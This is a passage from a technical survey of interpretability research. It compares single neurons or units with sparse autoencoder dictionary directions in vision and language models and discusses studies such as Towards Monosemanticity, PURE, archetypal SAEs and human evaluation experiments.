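Neurons did worst on rare, specific features. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the best transcoder feature and the best neuron, then checked whether the example that activated each one most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6 per cent of phrases with transcoder features, and for almost none with neurons.

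Neurons passed for 20.1 per cent of phrases in Gemma 4 26B A4B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons but uses only some of them for each word. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition because they can have more dedicated neurons. The result fits their prediction, although the models compared also differ in other ways.

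## What has replaced the single unit in vision models, and does it work better?

Many researchers now study directions from a learned dictionary instead of single units. They usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions. The dictionary can have many more entries than the layer has units, so features that share units can each have their own entry. In the two vision networks tested, people found learned directions easier to recognise than units. But dictionaries have problems that units don't, such as changing from one training run to the next.

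### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

Let x be the list of a layer's activations at one position in an image. The SAE computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x′ = Df + b

Each column of D is one dictionary entry, a direction of length 1, and f lists how active each entry is. E is a table of weights for working out f, and b and c are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

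L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction x′. The second penalises activity, which pushes the SAE to use few entries at a time. λ sets the balance between the two. Training the SAE doesn't change the network under study and needs no labels.

The two-unit layer from the last section, which stored cat faces, car fronts and lamps in three directions, shows why entries might be cleaner than units. A cat face gives the two units the values 0.87 and 0.5. The SAE could reproduce this exactly with one entry pointing towards cat faces, at an activation of 1, or with two entries pointing along the units, at activations of 0.87 and 0.5. The penalty is λ for the single entry and 1.37λ for the pair, so training favours the entry for cat faces. The second unit still responds to both cats and cars, but the dictionary has a separate entry for each.

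The penalty also makes activations slightly too low. With one correct entry, the loss for a cat face is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.1, the SAE reproduces only 95 per cent of the signal. A later design, the TopK SAE, avoids this by keeping only the K largest activations instead of penalising them all.

### *Towards Monosemanticity*

SAEs became central to the field with *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, including Olah, studied a small language model. Dictionary learning was already established, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) described similar work at about the same time.

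The Anthropic team had first tried to train models whose neurons each had one meaning, by making neurons fire so rarely that superposition would be unnecessary, but the neurons still had several meanings. Bricken and colleagues explain this with a model that has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token from four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the model gets that case right and guesses among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

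They then trained SAEs on 8 billion activation patterns from a layer of 512 neurons. The dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096. One author rated a sample of 162 entries and neurons for how easy they were to interpret, without knowing which were which. The examples came from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest. The median score out of 14 was 0 for neurons and 12 for entries. The sample left out 460 entries that never or almost never fired.

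To measure how much the dictionary missed, the team replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. This lost 21 per cent of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. With a dictionary of 131,072 entries, the loss was 5.5 per cent.

### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024) applied the method to InceptionV1, the network where circuit research began. The curve units that Cammarata and colleagues studied each prefer a different orientation, but they leave some orientations uncovered. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers, with two to eight times as many entries as units, and tested the entries on drawn curves. Some entries responded much like the known curve units, while others responded to curves at the orientations those units miss.

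These detectors were already in the network, spread over several units. This is good evidence that a list of single units can leave out simple features, because testing with drawn curves is precise and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of photographs.

Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary divided it into three entries: one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the SAE and trained two more with a higher λ. The double-curve entry became weaker and the two single-curve entries became stronger. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that the contents of a dictionary depend on λ, and the method provides no way to determine which value is right.

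The paper presents examples and does not test how common they are. For two of the five layers, Gorton trained the SAE on only one of the layer's parallel branches, which use filters of different sizes. Later experiments showed that many features are spread across branches, so those SAEs capture only part of some features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work.

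### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Another approach keeps the units but splits the polysemantic ones into the virtual units mentioned in the last section. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, start from the idea that if a unit responds to both cats and cars, different earlier units should activate it in each case. They take the 100 images that activate unit k most and calculate how much each unit i in the previous layer contributes:

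Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the earlier unit's activation, and the slope ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ shows how much unit k would rise if aᵢ rose slightly. For a picture of a cat, an eye unit with an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.5 contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2, while an inactive wheel unit contributes nothing. For a picture of a car, the wheel unit would contribute and the eye unit would not. A clustering program then sorts the 100 images into groups with similar contributions, and each group becomes a virtual unit. A new image belongs to whichever group its contributions are closest to.

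The team tested PURE on the next-to-last layer of three ResNets trained on ImageNet. It split one unit into lipstick and wild boar, and another into printed letters and orcas. They judged the groups by using CLIP to measure how similar the relevant parts of the images were. In all three networks, PURE separated the images better than a method that clusters them by the activations of the unit's own layer. That method takes in the whole picture, including things that have no effect on the unit.

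By this measure, a few hundred of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50 were clearly polysemantic. The true number may be higher, because the method uses only the 100 images that activate each unit most strongly. The researcher also has to choose the number of groups, so a unit with three meanings stays partly mixed if it is split into two. CLIP can also be wrong. One unit seemed to respond to triangular shapes, but CLIP put dogs' ears and toy windmills in separate groups. Dreyer and colleagues suggest human ratings as a further test.

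### Do people find learned directions easier to recognise?

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single units to learned directions in experiments with 481 people. The experiments used 80 units from ResNet-50 and 80 from VGG-16, spread over many layers.

For each unit, they found a matching direction. They took the 300 images that activated the unit most, broke down the layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and chose the direction that was most often the strongest. To find the ten directions, they used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), an older form of dictionary learning in which no weight can be negative. They preferred NMF to an SAE partly because its results are more stable.

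In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activated a unit or direction, and nine contrasting images on the left. They then chose which of two new images belonged with those on the right, so guessing would be correct half the time. Each participant saw only units or only directions.

In the first experiment, if all the images on one side showed monkeys, a participant could pick the right answer by subject without noticing the pattern that activates the unit. The team therefore chose contrasting images from the same or related ImageNet categories for the other two experiments.

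| Experiment | Correct with units | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, first version | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. In the second experiment, learned directions reduced the share of wrong answers by more than a third. People also did better with directions from deeper layers than from early ones, but depth had no significant effect for units.

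ResNet-50 looked easier to interpret than the other network when judged by learned directions, but the two were about equal when judged by units. Earlier studies that found no improvement in newer networks had tested only units, so their conclusion may not hold for directions.

Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 has more superposition, because its directions are spread over more units. They measured this with a score for each direction d in a layer of p units:

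(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the weights, and ‖d‖₂ is the length of d. The score is 1 for a single unit and 0 for a direction that weights all units equally. In a layer of 256 units, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them scores (16 − 10)/15 = 0.4. The average scores were 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG-16. This is only weak evidence of superposition, because features can be spread over many units without it.

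The experiments are the best direct evidence that people recognise learned directions more easily than units. They test only strong responses, because the images came from the top 150 for each unit or direction. A direction that covers one of a unit's several meanings will naturally have more consistent top images, but the results don't show how much of the layer's activity such directions explain. The team also learned a separate small dictionary for each unit and left dictionaries for whole layers to future work. They tested whether the network relies on the directions, and found that changing them affected its output at least as much as changing the matching units.

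### Dictionaries that change between training runs

Since 2024, researchers have trained SAEs on newer vision models, especially CLIP and DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extended the method to image generators and to models that handle both images and text. For the generators, it tested whether dictionary entries could be used to steer the generated image. It assessed SAEs favourably overall.

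Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found a serious problem with these dictionaries. They trained the same SAE four times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. They then paired the entries of two dictionaries so as to make the pairs as similar as possible, and took the average similarity:

stability = (1/n) Σ dᵢ·d′ᵢ

Here dᵢ and d′ᵢ are the two directions in a pair. The result would be 1 if both runs had learned the same n directions. For a TopK SAE trained on DINOv2, it was about 0.5. Fel and colleagues say that, as a first approximation, half of the concepts stay the same and half are new. An average of 0.5 would also result if every pair were 60 degrees apart, in which case hardly any concept would stay the same. Either way, a researcher who names the entries from one run can't assume that another run would find them. A trained network's units don't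 have this problem, because they are the same for everyone who studies the network.

Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, requires each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activation patterns, with positive weights that add up to 1, so training can't place an entry far from all the data. A relaxed version that allows small departures from this rule was about as stable as older methods such as NMF and reproduced the activations as well as ordinary SAEs did.

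A tight enough restriction would make any two runs agree, so stability alone doesn't show that a dictionary is correct. Fel and colleagues also tested whether entries matched the directions a classifier uses for its categories, and whether they separated objects mixed together in artificial images. The relaxed version did better than ordinary SAEs on these tests too.

### Scoring entries as if they were units

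Researchers often label an entry the same way they label a unit, by looking at the images that activate it most. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this works only if the entry responds to something at a particular place in the image. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), a program instead changes an entry's activation inside the vision model, and a language model describes the effect.

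Once entries have been matched to concepts, researchers can also score them much as network dissection scores units. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs labelled with attributes such as "striped belly", and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. They treated an entry as "on" in an image if its activation was above zero, and used the F1 score to measure how well the images where it was on matched the images with each label.

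They also let up to three entries represent a concept together. Suppose 100 photographs show a striped belly. One entry is on for 50 of them and for nothing else, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of 0.67. If a second entry is on for the other 50 except 10, and also for 10 photographs without a striped belly, then counting every photograph where either entry is on gives a precision, recall and F1 score of 0.9. Groups of entries matched the labels better than single entries in every type of SAE they tested. This resembles what Fong and Vedaldi found for units, and it means that one label per entry can also be too simple.

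The team tested whether an entry responds to the concept itself by using an image editor to change one attribute of a picture, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted. The entries for the new attribute should switch on, and those for the old one should switch off. If the share of pictures in which the "spotted" entries are on rises by 40 percentage points after the edit, and the share for "plain" falls by 30 points, the score is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70.

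Both measures gave trained SAEs much higher scores than untrained ones. One existing measure hardly distinguished the two, and another gave the untrained SAE the higher score.

Larger dictionaries were not always better. For a TopK SAE trained on CLIP's representations of the birds, the match with the labels improved up to 2,048 entries, but the score on edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain an entry that matches a label by coincidence, for example because it responds to a typical background. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries.

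In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested how well a written description of an entry predicts its activations. A program captioned 16 squares of each image. A language model described the entry using the captions and activations from five images that activated it strongly, then used that description to predict the activations in ten other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The table gives average scores over nine combinations of vision model and image collection, calculated from the team's results.

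| Type of SAE | Share of entries active | Variation reproduced | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty on activity | 50% | 96% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 94% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit (picks entries one by one) | 0.8% | 95% | 0.35 |

All three types reproduced the activations almost equally well, but their entries differed greatly in how predictable they were. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary is interpretable. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that most of the common measures of SAE quality did not agree with each other or with this score.

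The low correlations may make dictionaries look worse than they are. Half of the standard SAEs' entries were active at a time, which is hardly sparse, and any error in the captions lowers the score. The image collections were also small, at about 4,600 to 20,000 images, and Bricken and colleagues had found that more training data made entries clearer. On the other hand, half of the test images were ones that strongly activated the entry, and the rest were random. Correlation measured this way failed one of the checks by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng because it often doesn't detect when a label is too broad.

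The team compared the scores with those of human volunteers and found a correlation of 0.62, but the comparison used only 14 images and two entries. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 0.13 to 0.87.

### Splitting, merging and simpler methods

Klotz and colleagues describe several ways entries can fail to match concepts. In feature splitting, one concept is divided among several entries. Bricken and colleagues saw this when they enlarged their dictionary from 512 to 4,096 entries and went from one entry to three for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In feature absorption, a general entry stops responding to some of its cases because a more specific entry responds to them instead. Concepts that often occur together can also merge into one entry.

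The penalty on activity, which separated cats from cars in the earlier example, also helps to explain the last two problems. Suppose a layer represents "bird" and "owl" in perpendicular directions, and a picture of an owl activates both with a strength of 1. Using two separate entries would incur a penalty of 2λ. One entry halfway between the two directions can reproduce the same activations at a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training can therefore combine two concepts that a person would keep apart, producing an entry for owls that includes "bird" while the general bird entry stays inactive on owls.

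Bricken and colleagues view splitting more favourably. They suggest that similar features form clusters, and that a larger dictionary simply shows more detail. If so, there is no single correct dictionary size, and researchers can choose the level of detail they need. Another response is to change the SAE, as with Matryoshka SAEs, which learn smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. In tests by Klotz and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs kept improving at larger sizes on edited scenes, but generally scored lower than the other types.

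Dictionaries also do worse than simpler methods when the concept is known in advance. For each attribute, Klotz and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on CLIP's representations, and these classifiers matched the labels much better than any of the SAEs did. CLIP's representations therefore contain information about these attributes that small groups of dictionary entries don't capture.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the classifier learned from labelled examples of each attribute and the SAE had none. Like a concept activation vector, a classifier can find only a concept that someone has thought of, whereas an SAE can suggest new ones. For a known concept with good examples, a classifier is the better choice. Comparing the SAE's entries with the vision model's own units would be more informative for this question, but the main experiments compared them with classifiers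 and untrained SAEs.

Finally, entries can reflect the data more than the network. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a copy of their language model with randomly shuffled weights. This SAE's entries had a higher median score on their automatic test than those from the real model, because many of them responded to a single token, which is easy to describe. The human rater, however, preferred the entries from the real model. An entry may therefore get a high automatic score only because it follows something simple in the data.

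### The renewed case for units

Arora and colleagues found that small circuits of neurons can control a language model's choice of verb, which is also a criticism of earlier comparisons with SAEs. All four authors work at the research organisation Transluce, and one, Sarah Schwettmann, also worked on MILAN and MAIA.

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier studies put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways. The first was to measure a layer's output after its last set of weights had mixed the neurons together. When they measured the neurons themselves, before this mixing, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. The second was to use a noisy method for estimating how much each neuron mattered. A better method closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE entries.

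Neurons also avoid reconstruction error, because they are part of the network itself, and they need no extra training. A circuit made of dictionary entries describes an approximation of the network, and the part that the SAE fails to reproduce can affect the network's output without having a label.

In a second experiment, the team asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons that mattered for the answer and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were particularly meaningful. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Weakening the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

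This is good evidence that some neurons have a clear role in a particular task. But the team chose the 23 neurons by hand, and more than 200 others also contributed. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Arora and colleagues tested only language models, but their first criticism also matters for vision. Many vision dictionaries describe a model's final representation of an image, where we have less reason to expect single units to be meaningful than just after a ReLU. Comparing SAE entries with units there could make units look worse than they are. Colin and colleagues avoided this problem in their human experiments by using the values after ReLU, and people still found learned directions easier to recognise than single units.

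The closest counterpart in a vision network is the ski resort experiment, in which a small group of units was enough for most of the task. Bau and colleagues did not compare those units with learned directions, so the experiment can't show which would give the smaller or clearer circuit.
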